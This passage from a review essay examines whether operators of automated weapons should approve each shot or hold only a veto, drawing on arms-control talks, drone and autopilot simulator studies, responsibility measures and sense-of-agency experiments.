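| Attack on targets that people chose during planning | A person approves the attack, after checking that nothing has changed |
| Attack on people or occupied vehicles in a place without civilians, such as the open sea or a desert | A person approves each target |
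| Weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm | Strong reason to keep to the strict default |
| Weapon that attacks without any further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target is still clearly a person's |

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to ensure that a person can catch the machine's mistakes, that someone is legally responsible if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime, and that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They think a veto can meet these requirements for missile defence but don't trust it more widely. Faster weapons could reduce supervision to a formality, and the two argue that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override the machine.

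Their treatment of occupied vehicles improves on the US exemption because it makes a distinction people care about, between a missile and a helicopter, whereas the word "materiel" could cover both. They also treat the presence of friendly forces as a relevant property of a place, so states could write an exception that lets Phalanx fire by default when the sea around it is empty but requires approval when friendly aircraft are within range.

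Such a rule would be difficult to apply. A warship under attack cannot always know what is nearby, and approval may be least practical when several missiles are arriving. Somebody would also have to change the gun's mode whenever a friendly aircraft came or went, giving people more chances to forget or misunderstand the setting. The 2003 attempt to make Patriot safer by putting its launchers on standby went wrong in this way.

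The second of the three jobs concerns criminal responsibility, though it sounds like the operator's sense of accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue well that the firing rule should depend on the weapon's purpose and surroundings, and they could be right whether or not a veto makes operators feel less accountable.

### The UN talks in November 2026

Exceptions of this kind would need international agreement, which states are far from reaching. They discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Supporters of a veto, of approval and of Horowitz's view can all accept that principle, because all of them claim to keep a person responsible.

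The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013, is only a little more definite. Many states support the idea but disagree about what makes control meaningful. The United States has consistently opposed the phrase because, as Horowitz explains, it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet.

The treaty's members held a conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) explained beforehand that what they were to discuss could become the basis of a new agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels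 Times, 2026).

The talks ran overnight into Saturday 21 November, and the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, described this more favourably as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

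The conference therefore produced no binding rule on whether an operator must approve each attack or may simply supervise and intervene, or on how much time a supervisor must have to stop an attack. A navy that leaves a gun in automatic mode still has to follow the existing laws of war, but is otherwise bound mostly by its own government's policy.

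## Drone-control simulations that compared approval with veto

A navy that can run the same gun in either mode needs to know how well its crews perform in each. Researchers have compared approval with veto in simulators, mostly by asking one person to supervise several drones. They recorded errors, speed, workload and awareness of the situation. They did not measure whether operators felt accountable, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about the moral claim.

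### How unjudged cases separate the two rules

Suppose a machine proposes 100 engagements, of which 95 are against real threats and 5 are mistakes. The operator has time to judge 70 per cent of the real threats and 70 per cent of the mistakes. He rejects 80 per cent of the mistakes he judges and never rejects a real threat.

The operator therefore judges 3.5 of the five mistakes and lets 0.7 of those through under either rule. He runs out of time to judge the other 1.5 mistakes and 28.5 real threats. The weapon fires at all of these under a veto and at none under approval.

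| Result per 100 proposals | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the operator judged and let through | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mistakes the operator had no time to judge, and the weapon fired on | 0 | 1.5 |
| All wrongful firings | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Real threats left unengaged | 28.5 | 0 |

In general, if the machine makes *w* mistakes, and the operator judges a share *j* of them in time and rejects a share *r* of those, then there are *wj*(1 − *r*) wrongful firings under approval and *w*(1 − *jr*) under a veto. The difference is *w*(1 − *j*), the number of mistakes that the operator didn't judge in time. It doesn't depend on *r*, the operator's skill at spotting mistakes, so training that improves this skill reduces wrongful firings by the same number under both rules. The difference shrinks only if operators judge more cases in time or the machine makes fewer mistakes.

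In this example, a veto leads to 1.5 more wrongful firings than approval but stops 28.5 more threats, or 19 for each extra wrongful firing. Approval is the better rule only if a wrongful firing is more than 19 times as bad as a missed threat. The ratio depends on the machine. In Iraq, Patriot shot down nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, which gives a rough ratio of only 4.5.

This arithmetic depends on operators judging as many proposals, and judging them as well, under either rule, which they may not do. A supervisor who doesn't have to press anything may stop looking closely, or may use the time saved to look more closely.

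### Ruff's experiments and a test on students

In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper published a comparison of manual control, management by consent and management by exception, in which one person supervised several simulated aircraft searching for targets. Consent had clear performance advantages over the other two. It also gave operators better situation awareness than exception did, according to Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, a master's thesis that reviews this work. In a 2004 follow-up, Ruff and other colleagues found that exception led to poorer performance and a higher workload.

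The workload result is surprising because a veto is supposed to save the operator effort. One possible reason is that an operator with a veto has to check each proposal before the countdown ends. An operator who must approve each action can leave a proposal waiting while dealing with something else, and the only consequence is delay.

Reynolds compared approval with veto using 24 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University: eight trainee pilots, eight trainee air traffic controllers and eight students of human factors. Each student worked under both rules, in random order. A simulated drone flew a fixed route and took 15 pictures of vehicles on the ground. Software drew a red box around every vehicle it classed as a threat, and was right 80 per cent of the time. The student had to correct the boxes where necessary and then accept or reject each picture.

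Under the approval rule, the computer processed the picture only after the student approved it. Under the veto rule, the computer processed it after 15 seconds unless the student acted first or pressed a button to restart the clock. The students also had to respond to intruding aircraft and to a light that warned of faults.

| Measure | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures handled correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
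| Average time per picture | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Average time to deal with a fault warning | 8.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Average time to deal with an intruding aircraft | 7.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in workload or awareness. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) reported the same finding in a journal article, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*. A study of 24 people can easily miss a small effect, but the accuracy scores make a large one unlikely, because Reynolds's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about two percentage points either side of zero.

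The students needed less than four seconds for an average picture and had 15, so they can seldom have run out of time. In the terms of the worked example, *j* was close to 1, so the two rules should produce nearly the same errors. More interestingly, the veto didn't make the students careless. They scored over 95 per cent under both rules, while accepting every box would have scored about 80. But the sessions were short and busy, unlike most shifts at a Patriot battery, and the students' mistakes couldn't kill anyone.

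### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) ran a more demanding experiment, reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, in which 12 people supervised four drones on a bombing mission. Nine were officer cadets or serving US Air Force officers. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person flew two half-hour missions. Both missions had 19 targets, but one had 7 changes of plan and the other had 13. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

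The experimenters assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves when they reached a target at the right time. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a countdown box appeared that let the operator veto the action. At the other three levels, the operator had to order each firing and received a different kind of planning help at each level: a table of times, a coloured timeline, or a timeline with suggestions for postponing some targets.

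None of the levels tested was approval in the strict sense, because the computer never proposed a shot and waited for an answer. Mitchell and his co-authors left out level 5, which works that way, because they thought it too similar to the levels they were testing. The experiment therefore lacked the comparison that matters most for the moral argument, between strict approval and veto, but it did compare drones that held fire by default with drones that fired by default.

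Occasionally, a message from intelligence, with an audible alert, removed a target from the list. If a drone destroyed that target anyway, the experimenters counted a wrongful firing. Over the two missions, each person had nominally five chances to make this mistake, or 60 for the whole group. It happened eight times, seven of them in the mission with more changes of plan. The people with only a table of times made this mistake most often, and those with a veto made it more often than the two middle groups.

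The report's opening summary mentions only the wrongful firings that occurred under the veto. With three people in each group, the differences between levels were far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.878), so the experiment doesn't show that a veto leads to more wrongful firings than ordering each shot.

The veto did best on several other measures. Drones spent less time waiting for attention, and operators understood the current situation better, though they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Operators' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between levels. But those with a veto were as slow to answer questions from headquarters as those who had only the table, which suggests that they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues thought operators with a veto had to work harder mentally to keep up with drones they were not directing.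 That would fit the higher workload in Ruff's 2004 study.

The operators correctly cancelled an automatic arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. In the other eight cases they deleted the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. The experimenters thought this might be automation bias. They suggested that operators saw the routes as their own job and the firing as the computer's, and so were reluctant to interfere with the firing.

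If that is right, it is close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer. But it is inferred from the buttons three people pressed, and they may have gone to the list and deleted the target simply because they had just read that it was off the list. Nobody asked these operators whose job they thought the firing was. Even if they thought it was the computer's, they might still have felt answerable for a drone that hit the wrong target.

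### Noticing that something is wrong

In the same experiment, operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them caused 63 per cent of the drones' waiting time in the quieter mission and 72 per cent in the busier one. Slow decisions and queues of drones caused much less. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that any estimate of how many drones one person can control has to include such waits. They also matter for the choice of firing rule, because a longer veto window doesn't help if the operator hasn't noticed that there is a case to judge.

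Interviews with working drone pilots suggest that much can depend on the pilots' own watchfulness. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed five Royal Air Force pilots and four commercial ones for *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), and each described an occasion when they had stepped in on their own initiative. In three of the nine cases, the aircraft had developed a fault that the system had not yet reported. The others involved bad weather, other aircraft or pilots correcting their own input. The study did not compare approval with veto, and because the researchers asked for incidents that had ended without a crash, the interviews can't be used to estimate how often pilots fail to notice a problem.

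A supervisor who notices something odd still has to decide when to act. Dekker and Woods studied this problem with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, and called it the dilemma of management by exception. A supervisor who steps in early has little evidence that the machine is wrong, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to use it.

### When pilots approve what they have not understood

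The 206 airline pilots whom Olson and Sarter surveyed for *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred approval, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when they had little time, a heavy workload or a task of low importance. These considerations conflict when the task is firing a weapon. An incoming missile leaves little time, which favours a veto, but the decision to fire is extremely important, which favours approval.

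Pilots do not always use the control that approval gives them. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were worst at catching cases in which the automation did more than they expected.

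Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check only the instruments that should confirm what they expect, rather than scanning them all, and so miss anything else the automation does. In some flight computers, for instance, choosing a different landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions entered for the descent. A pilot who expects only the runway to change has no reason to check the altitudes.

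By Hawley's account, the Patriot tactical director in the F/A-18 case likewise consented to less than the machine then did.

Approval can lose its advantage over a veto if the operator rejects too few mistakes. Suppose the operator in the worked example rejects only 20 per cent of the mistakes he judges. Approval then gives 2.8 wrongful firings, more than the 2.2 that a better operator would allow with a veto. Olson and Sarter's experiment showed that a keypress is weak evidence that somebody understood and accepted what was about to happen. It had no veto group, so it can't show which rule would have served the pilots better.

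### The share of a decision that belongs to the operator

An operator may approve a decision while contributing little to it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure a person's actual contribution to an outcome. They called this contribution causal responsibility and distinguished it from the person's assigned duties and legal liability.

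Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has none. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *X* the operator's choice to fire or hold fire. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. The operator's responsibility is

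*H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*).

The result is 0 if the recommendation settles what the operator will do, and 1 if the operator's choices are independent of it.

Suppose the machine recommends firing on half of all tracks, and the operator overturns 2 per cent of those recommendations and never fires without one. When the machine recommends holding fire, the operator's action is certain. When it recommends firing, the remaining uncertainty is 0.14 bits, the entropy of a 98-to-2 split. The average over all tracks is 0.07 bits. The operator fires on 49 per cent of all tracks, and the entropy of that split is almost exactly one bit. The operator's share is the ratio of these two entropies, about 0.07.

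An operator who overturns 20 per cent of the recommendations has a share of about 0.37. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits for half of the tracks, which averages 0.36 bits across all tracks. The total uncertainty is 0.97 bits because the operator fires on 40 per cent of tracks.

The measure captures how far operators depart from the machine's recommendations, not how well they judge them. An operator who overturns one recommendation in five at random gets the same 0.37 as one who overturns exactly the fifth that are wrong. An operator who studies every track carefully but works with a machine that is nearly always right scores close to zero. A low share therefore does not prove negligence or a weak sense of accountability.

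### What the measure leaves out

Douer and Meyer's formula for causal responsibility has no term for what happens if the operator does nothing. If an operator judges every track in time and makes the same decisions whether the rule is approval or veto, the weapon fires at the same tracks. The operator's share of responsibility is then the same in the loop, where they must approve each shot, as on the loop, where they can only stop it. This is because the formula leaves out time, an omission Douer and Meyer acknowledge.

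Approval and veto no longer give equal shares once the operator can run out of time. If the operator who overturns 20 per cent of recommendations judges only 70 per cent of them before the deadline, and the calculation counts whatever the weapon does as his choice, his share is about 0.58 under approval and 0.30 under a veto. The approval figure is higher than the 0.37 he would have had with unlimited time, so the measure, applied in this way, would make a slow operator look more responsible than a prompt one. This happens because the weapon holds fire against the machine's advice when he fails to answer, and the formula treats this as his decision, although he made none.

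An older model that Douer and Meyer discuss gives a very different result. It defines a person's responsibility for a single past outcome as 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of other things that would have had to change before that person's action made the difference. An operator who approved a shot could have prevented it alone, so *N* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. The same is true of a supervisor who had time to veto the shot and did not.

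Douer and Meyer consider this model of limited use to designers, who need to know a person's average contribution over many future decisions, most of them uncertain. But an inquiry into one death examines one decision. A supervisor could have an average share of 0.07 and still have been fully able to prevent that shot. The argument about the last person able to stop it relies on that ability.

### Calculated and felt responsibility

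Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether their theoretical values for responsibility match how people act and how responsible they feel. Participants in two laboratory experiments sorted ambiguous cases into two categories with the help of an automated classifier. The experimenters varied how good the classifier was.

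The researchers compared three measures of the human contribution. The theoretical share is what the formula gives for a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the classifier is. Such a person needs less evidence to declare a danger after an alarm than without one, and defers more to a classifier that is better than they are. The measured share comes from participants' actual choices. The subjective share is participants' own assessment of their contribution.

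The theoretical share correlated strongly with the other two. People helped by a much better classifier contributed less and felt that they did. However, participants who were poor at the task and had a superior classifier relied on it less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

This is some of the most relevant evidence in the engineering literature because it suggests that operators may feel they contribute little whenever the machine is much better than they are, even if nothing happens without their approval. That would help explain how the doctors in Cummings's APACHE example could feel that the computer had made the decision. But participants assessed how much they had contributed rather than whether they would have to answer for the result, and the task involved sorting cases, not killing people.

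These experiments also did not compare approval with veto, and there is reason to think the default affects feelings in a way the formula does not account for. In the virtual pinball experiment, participants felt less like the cause of the ball's movement when they chose to let the default stand, even though they had just as much control over the ball.

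## Flight-simulator experiments on the feeling of control

The pinball experiment involved no automation in the usual sense, but other psychologists have measured how the sense of agency changes when an autopilot, a robot arm or a computer takes over part of a task. The sense of agency often falls as the machine does more, and it can fall even when a person must still act before the machine proceeds.

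### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they felt that they caused an event or controlled a device. But their answers may be biased if they guess what the experimenter hopes to hear, or work out afterwards who did what instead of reporting what they felt.

Researchers use intentional binding to get round these problems. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure, in which people watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. They report where the hand was when they pressed a key and, in separate trials, where it was when they heard a tone they had not caused. When the keypress is then made to trigger the tone, people tend to place the keypress later and the tone earlier, so the two seem closer together. Some experimenters leave out the clock and ask people how long the interval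 lasted. With either method, researchers take a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

### Four ways to avoid another aircraft

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in an autopilot task. The 13 participants worked at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and none were expert at controlling aircraft. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way. To avoid it, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it on the autopilot and engage it. A green light and a short sound marked the engagement. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved, and the participant estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

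The experimenters based their four levels of automation on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Who chose the heading | Who set it | Who engaged it | If the participant did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Participant | The aircraft kept its course |
| Computer | Participant | Participant | The aircraft kept its course |
| Computer | Computer | Participant | The aircraft kept its course |
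| Computer | Computer | Computer | The aircraft changed course |

Participants did nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, their estimates of the delay grew longer and their ratings fell (*p* < 0.01 for each comparison). Automation had a large overall effect on both the estimates (*F*(3,36) = 26.15, partial eta squared = 0.69) and the ratings (*F*(3,36) = 46.20, partial eta squared = 0.79). Partial eta squared is the share of otherwise unexplained variance that automation accounted for. The effect on the estimates varied with the length of the delay (*F*(6,72) = 8.46) and was not significant at 0.75 seconds.

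Within each participant, longer estimates also went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each correlation rests on only four pairs of numbers, one for each level of automation. Any two quantities that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly across four levels, even if one were unrelated to agency, such as how busy the participant was.

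The fall in the ratings is also partly unsurprising. Participants had less to do with the manoeuvre at each step, and Berberian and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflected this.

### The missing veto

Participants who only pressed the engage button approved a course that the computer had chosen and set, which is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale. Participants who only watched could not stop the manoeuvre, which is closer to level 7. None of the four conditions offered a veto, which leaves a supervisor able to prevent the action. Compared with pressing the button, watching removed both the keypress and the power to prevent the manoeuvre, so the experiment can't show which of the two losses lowered the ratings.

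The experiment does show that the feeling of control can weaken while the default stays the same. In three of the four conditions, the aircraft kept its course until the participant pressed the button. Participants still felt less like the cause when the computer chose the heading, and even less so when the computer also set it. The same may be true of the doctors in Cummings's APACHE example.

Another pinball experiment, by Weller and colleagues, comes closer to filling the gap. At the start of each trial, participants decided whether to press the key or let the default stand. A progress bar then filled over 1 to 1.5 seconds. If they had chosen not to press, they heard a click and the ball went the default way. In a comparison condition, participants saw the same bar and heard the same click but had no choice. The experiment had two versions, with agency ratings from 26 and 37 people.

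| What the participant did | Mean agency rating, first version | Mean agency rating, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to press the key | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| Chose to let the default stand | 48.2 | 37.9 |
| Watched, with no choice | 14.4 | 13.1 |

Letting the default stand came roughly halfway between pressing the key and watching. If weapon operators reacted the same way, having only a veto would weaken their feeling of having caused the shot but leave it well above a bystander's. But the participants who pressed the key were carrying out their own choice. An operator approving a machine's choice may feel less agency, so the gap between approval and veto could be smaller. The participants also had to commit to a choice before the bar started to fill, whereas a supervisor can veto the shot at any time before the countdown ends.

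### Joysticks and robot arms

More automation does not always reduce the sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while a computer secretly reduced their errors by a set percentage. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor.

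With 33 per cent assistance, participants felt more in control than with none. At 66, 80, 85 and 90 per cent, their ratings did not differ reliably from those for unaided control. They felt less in control than when unaided only at 95 per cent and above, although they rated their performance higher there than at lower levels. Ueda and colleagues explain that people compare the result they expect from their own movements with the result they see. People can attribute a little help to themselves, but when the cursor follows the target perfectly despite their clumsy steering, they notice that they aren't causing it.

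Participants felt less in control under full automation even though they had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor disappeared if they stopped for more than a second. A weapon operator who has to press a key for every shot might also feel little control if the keypress seemed to make no difference.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found a more general decline. In their study, 24 people guided a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The direction of the arm's movement was a weighted mixture of the person's command and the computer's:

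movement = *α* × computer's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command.

At *α* = 0 the person steered alone, and at *α* = 1 the computer chose the direction. As *α* rose, the arm took shorter paths but participants' agency ratings fell. The differences were clearest in the middle of the range. The arm stayed still unless the participant worked the joystick, so the default never changed, as in most of the autopilot conditions.

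The participants' knowledge of the assistance may explain part of the disagreement. Collier and colleagues had taught their participants how the robot's help worked, while Ueda's did not know they were getting any. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more in control with assistance even when they knew about it. The tasks also differed. A cursor that stays on its target can look like the result of good steering, but a robot arm that moves at an angle to the joystick visibly departs from the person's command.

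Neither task closely resembles a decision to fire, which an operator makes once rather than adjusting from moment to moment. The autopilot experiment is closer in this respect, because the computer took over whole stages of a decision instead of blending its commands with the person's.

When Collier and colleagues let participants set *α* with a dial, the average setting was at or close to 0.5 in 54 per cent of trials. The dial started at 0.5 each time, and the researchers suspect that this default influenced how much control participants kept for themselves.

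### Less agency, fewer risks

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that people who felt less in control became more cautious, though one might expect them to become reckless because the outcome no longer seems to be theirs. Participants inflated a balloon on a screen and earned a little money with each pump. They could stop at any time and keep the money, but if the balloon burst, they lost what they had earned from it.

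The first experiment, with 55 students, resembles a comparison of the two firing rules. In the manual condition, the balloon grew only when the student pressed a key. In the automatic condition, the student started it, and the computer then added a pump every 0.3 seconds until the student stopped it. On balloons that did not burst, students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when pumping by hand, but stopped the computer earlier, after an average of 14.8 (*p* < 0.001).

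Automation may not have made the students more careful. A student who wanted to stop at 17 pumps had to react in time, and may have pressed early to avoid overshooting. Stopping early may also have reduced their earnings. If every bursting point was equally likely, a student would have earned most by stopping at about 22 pumps.

Chen and Zhang did not measure agency in that experiment, but they did in the next, with 43 students. The computer now did all the pumping, and the conditions differed only in how the pumping started. Students rated their control over the inflation from 1 to 7. The average was 5.12 when they could start the pumping with any key at any time, 4.58 when the computer specified the key, 4.10 when it specified both the key and the time, and 3.77 when the pumping started by itself. Students let the balloon grow to 20.5 pumps when the pumping started by itself, slightly less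 than the 21.7 when they chose the time but not the key.

The students had the same power to stop the balloon in every condition, so the ratings depended on who had started the inflation. This is relevant to Horowitz's view that human judgement over Phalanx lies in the decision to switch it on. An officer who activates the automatic mode may feel more control over its shots than one who takes over a watch with the mode already on, even if both have the same hold-fire control. But the students started each inflation only seconds before it mattered, whereas the officer may have activated the mode much earlier.

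Chen and Zhang conclude that the weaker sense of agency fully explains why students took fewer risks. They base this on a statistical analysis of ratings that students gave after each balloon. But students may have felt more in control because they had just let a balloon grow large without it bursting. The analysis also pooled the unburst balloons from all students, although balloons from the same student are not independent, so the result is probably less certain than it appears.

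The experiments still count against the simple prediction that a supervisor who feels less agency will let more shots through. But the students risked their own small winnings, while a supervisor who lets a countdown run risks someone else's life. Holding fire also may not feel like the safe choice, as on the Vincennes.

### Announcing the machine's next action

Designers may be able to restore some of the lost feeling of control. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested messages that told people what an automated system was about to do. In two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, the messages improved people's performance and made them more willing to accept the system's actions. According to a later article by Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control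 and acceptability*, the messages also strengthened people's sense of agency.

A veto window has to include an announcement of this kind, since a supervisor can't stop an action without knowing it is coming. If Le Goff and colleagues' result carries over to weapons, the countdown might preserve some of the supervisor's sense of agency that would be lost with a level 7 weapon, which reports only after it has fired. A designer could add the same announcement to an approval system, so this isn't an advantage of the veto over approval.

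Vantrepotte and colleagues tested another kind of information, the computer's confidence in its choice. Their participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed a key to avoid it. In some trials the computer chose, and the participant had to press the key it had selected. Participants had a stronger sense of agency when the computer also displayed its confidence.

That result is encouraging, but it also suggests that a display can strengthen the feeling of control without giving anyone more control, because participants could not refuse the computer's choice whether or not they saw its confidence. A navy that judged its firing rules by its crews' sense of agency could therefore get better ratings just by changing the display. The study also measured the sense of agency only through intentional binding, and other researchers dispute whether that measures agency at all.

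### Does intentional binding measure agency?

Researchers first connected binding with intention partly because it seemed to disappear when people moved involuntarily, for example when a magnetic pulse to the brain made a finger twitch. But people can't predict a twitch that someone else triggers, and unpredictability can distort how they perceive time. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, cite an experiment that controlled for predictability and found no difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary movements.

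They also identified a flaw in many experiments that compare pressing a key with watching. Moving one's hand can affect the perception of time, so a shorter estimate might come from the movement rather than from a feeling of having caused something. To separate the two effects, they ran one experiment with this flaw and one without it, each with 40 people.

In the flawed version, participants either pressed a key that turned a white symbol yellow or watched a symbol appear and change colour. They then held down the space bar to reproduce the interval before the colour change. Their reproductions were too short by an average of 149 milliseconds after a keypress and 79 milliseconds after watching. The greater shortening after a keypress is the usual binding effect.

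In the corrected version, participants pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the key again turned a white symbol yellow. In the other, the symbols had already been changing colour at random, so the change after the keypress looked as if it would have happened anyway. Participants rated their agency at 79 out of 100 for the white symbol and 26 for the others, but they fell short by almost the same amount in both conditions, 131 and 143 milliseconds. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of the size expected from earlier studies.

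Other work supports this. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports binding after mechanical causes as well as intentional actions. *The sense of agency in near and far space* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people either pressed a button to switch on a light or had an experimenter push their finger down on it. Binding was no stronger when people pressed the button themselves. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the results of movement.

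*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a set of meta-analyses in *Psychological Bulletin*, still calls the measure reliable and quantitative. Movement also cannot explain one result from the pinball experiments. In the second progress-bar version, when the true delay was 700 milliseconds, people estimated 565 if they had chosen to let the default stand and 608 if they had no choice, although they did not press a key in either case. But the difference was not reliable at shorter delays, and binding was mostly unrelated to people's agency ratings.

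In the autopilot experiment, Gutzeit and colleagues' criticism matters most at the step to full automation. Participants who only watched pressed no key, so they judged the interval from the green light, and their longer estimates may reflect the missing keypress. The other three conditions all included a keypress, so movement at the moment of engagement can't explain why estimates differed among them, though differences in attention or effort might. The ratings don't depend on binding and fell at every step, so they are better evidence that automation weakened the feeling of control.

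### Causing a manoeuvre and answering for a death

Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would not measure felt accountability. The autopilot participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused a manoeuvre, but people can feel that they caused something without feeling that they must answer for it. A gunner who fires at a target chosen by a commander may feel certain that he fired the shot and still think that the commander should explain the decision. People can also feel that they must answer for something they barely controlled. A driver who hits a child running into the road may have had no chance to stop, yet still feel answerable to the parents.

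In the original pinball experiment, ratings of agency and responsibility tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.84. But participants rated how responsible they felt for pressing or not pressing a key, and nobody was hurt either way. Gutzeit and colleagues used the word "responsible" in their agency question, which was about a symbol turning yellow. In such a task, being responsible for an event means little more than having caused it. When someone has died, an operator's sense of responsibility may also depend on what the job required, what the operator could have known and who is asking for an explanation.

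A terrible outcome might also change the sense of agency itself, but the direction is unclear. Weller and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed: some studies found a stronger sense of agency over good outcomes, some over bad ones, and others found no difference.

Feeling that one caused a launch and feeling answerable for it could differ most when the machine fires unless a supervisor vetoes it. A supervisor might let the countdown run and then learn that the target was an airliner. The supervisor may sincerely feel that the machine fired the missile, and so give a low rating for having caused the launch, but still feel fully answerable for the deaths because stopping the missile was the supervisor's job.

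## Experiments on felt responsibility for harm

To find out whether a supervisor who lets a firing countdown run out still feels responsible for the resulting deaths, researchers have to ask about responsibility in a task where someone could be hurt, even if only in a fictional scenario. Several groups have done something like this with military cadets, health workers and members of the public. Participants usually felt less responsible when a machine made more of the decisions. But none of these experiments varied only what would happen if the participant did nothing, so none cleanly compares approval with veto.

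### Cadets deciding whether to attack

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 31 third- and fourth-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. The cadets knew the basics of the law of armed conflict. They looked at a simplified radar display with 100 grey cells, each representing ten allied soldiers. On two-thirds of the trials, a white cell marked an enemy's position.

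An enemy left alone would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies. Their risk of being killed was 50 per cent in the nearest ring of cells and fell to 10 per cent in the fifth. Multiplying the number of allies in danger by the risk gives the expected number of allied deaths from an attack.

| Allies in danger | Ring 1 (50%) | Ring 2 (40%) | Ring 3 (30%) | Ring 4 (20%) | Ring 5 (10%) |
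|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Holding fire was certain to result in five deaths. Attacking was the less deadly choice in seven of the 15 dilemmas, holding fire was in seven, and the two were equal in one. Each cadet faced all 15 dilemmas three times, each time with a different kind of help from the computer. The dilemmas were mixed with 30 easy trials that had either no enemy or no allies nearby.

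In the block of trials with the least help, the computer only outlined the danger area. In another, it added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. In a third, it recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected losses, though the cadets didn't know how it worked this out.

In all three blocks, a cadet had to press a key to attack and then press it again to confirm. Holding fire also took two presses, of a different key, so it was an action rather than an omission. The display stayed up for at most 15 seconds, and Salatino and colleagues don't say what the program did if a cadet let the time run out. The recommendation is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale, and no block gave the cadets a veto.

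After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

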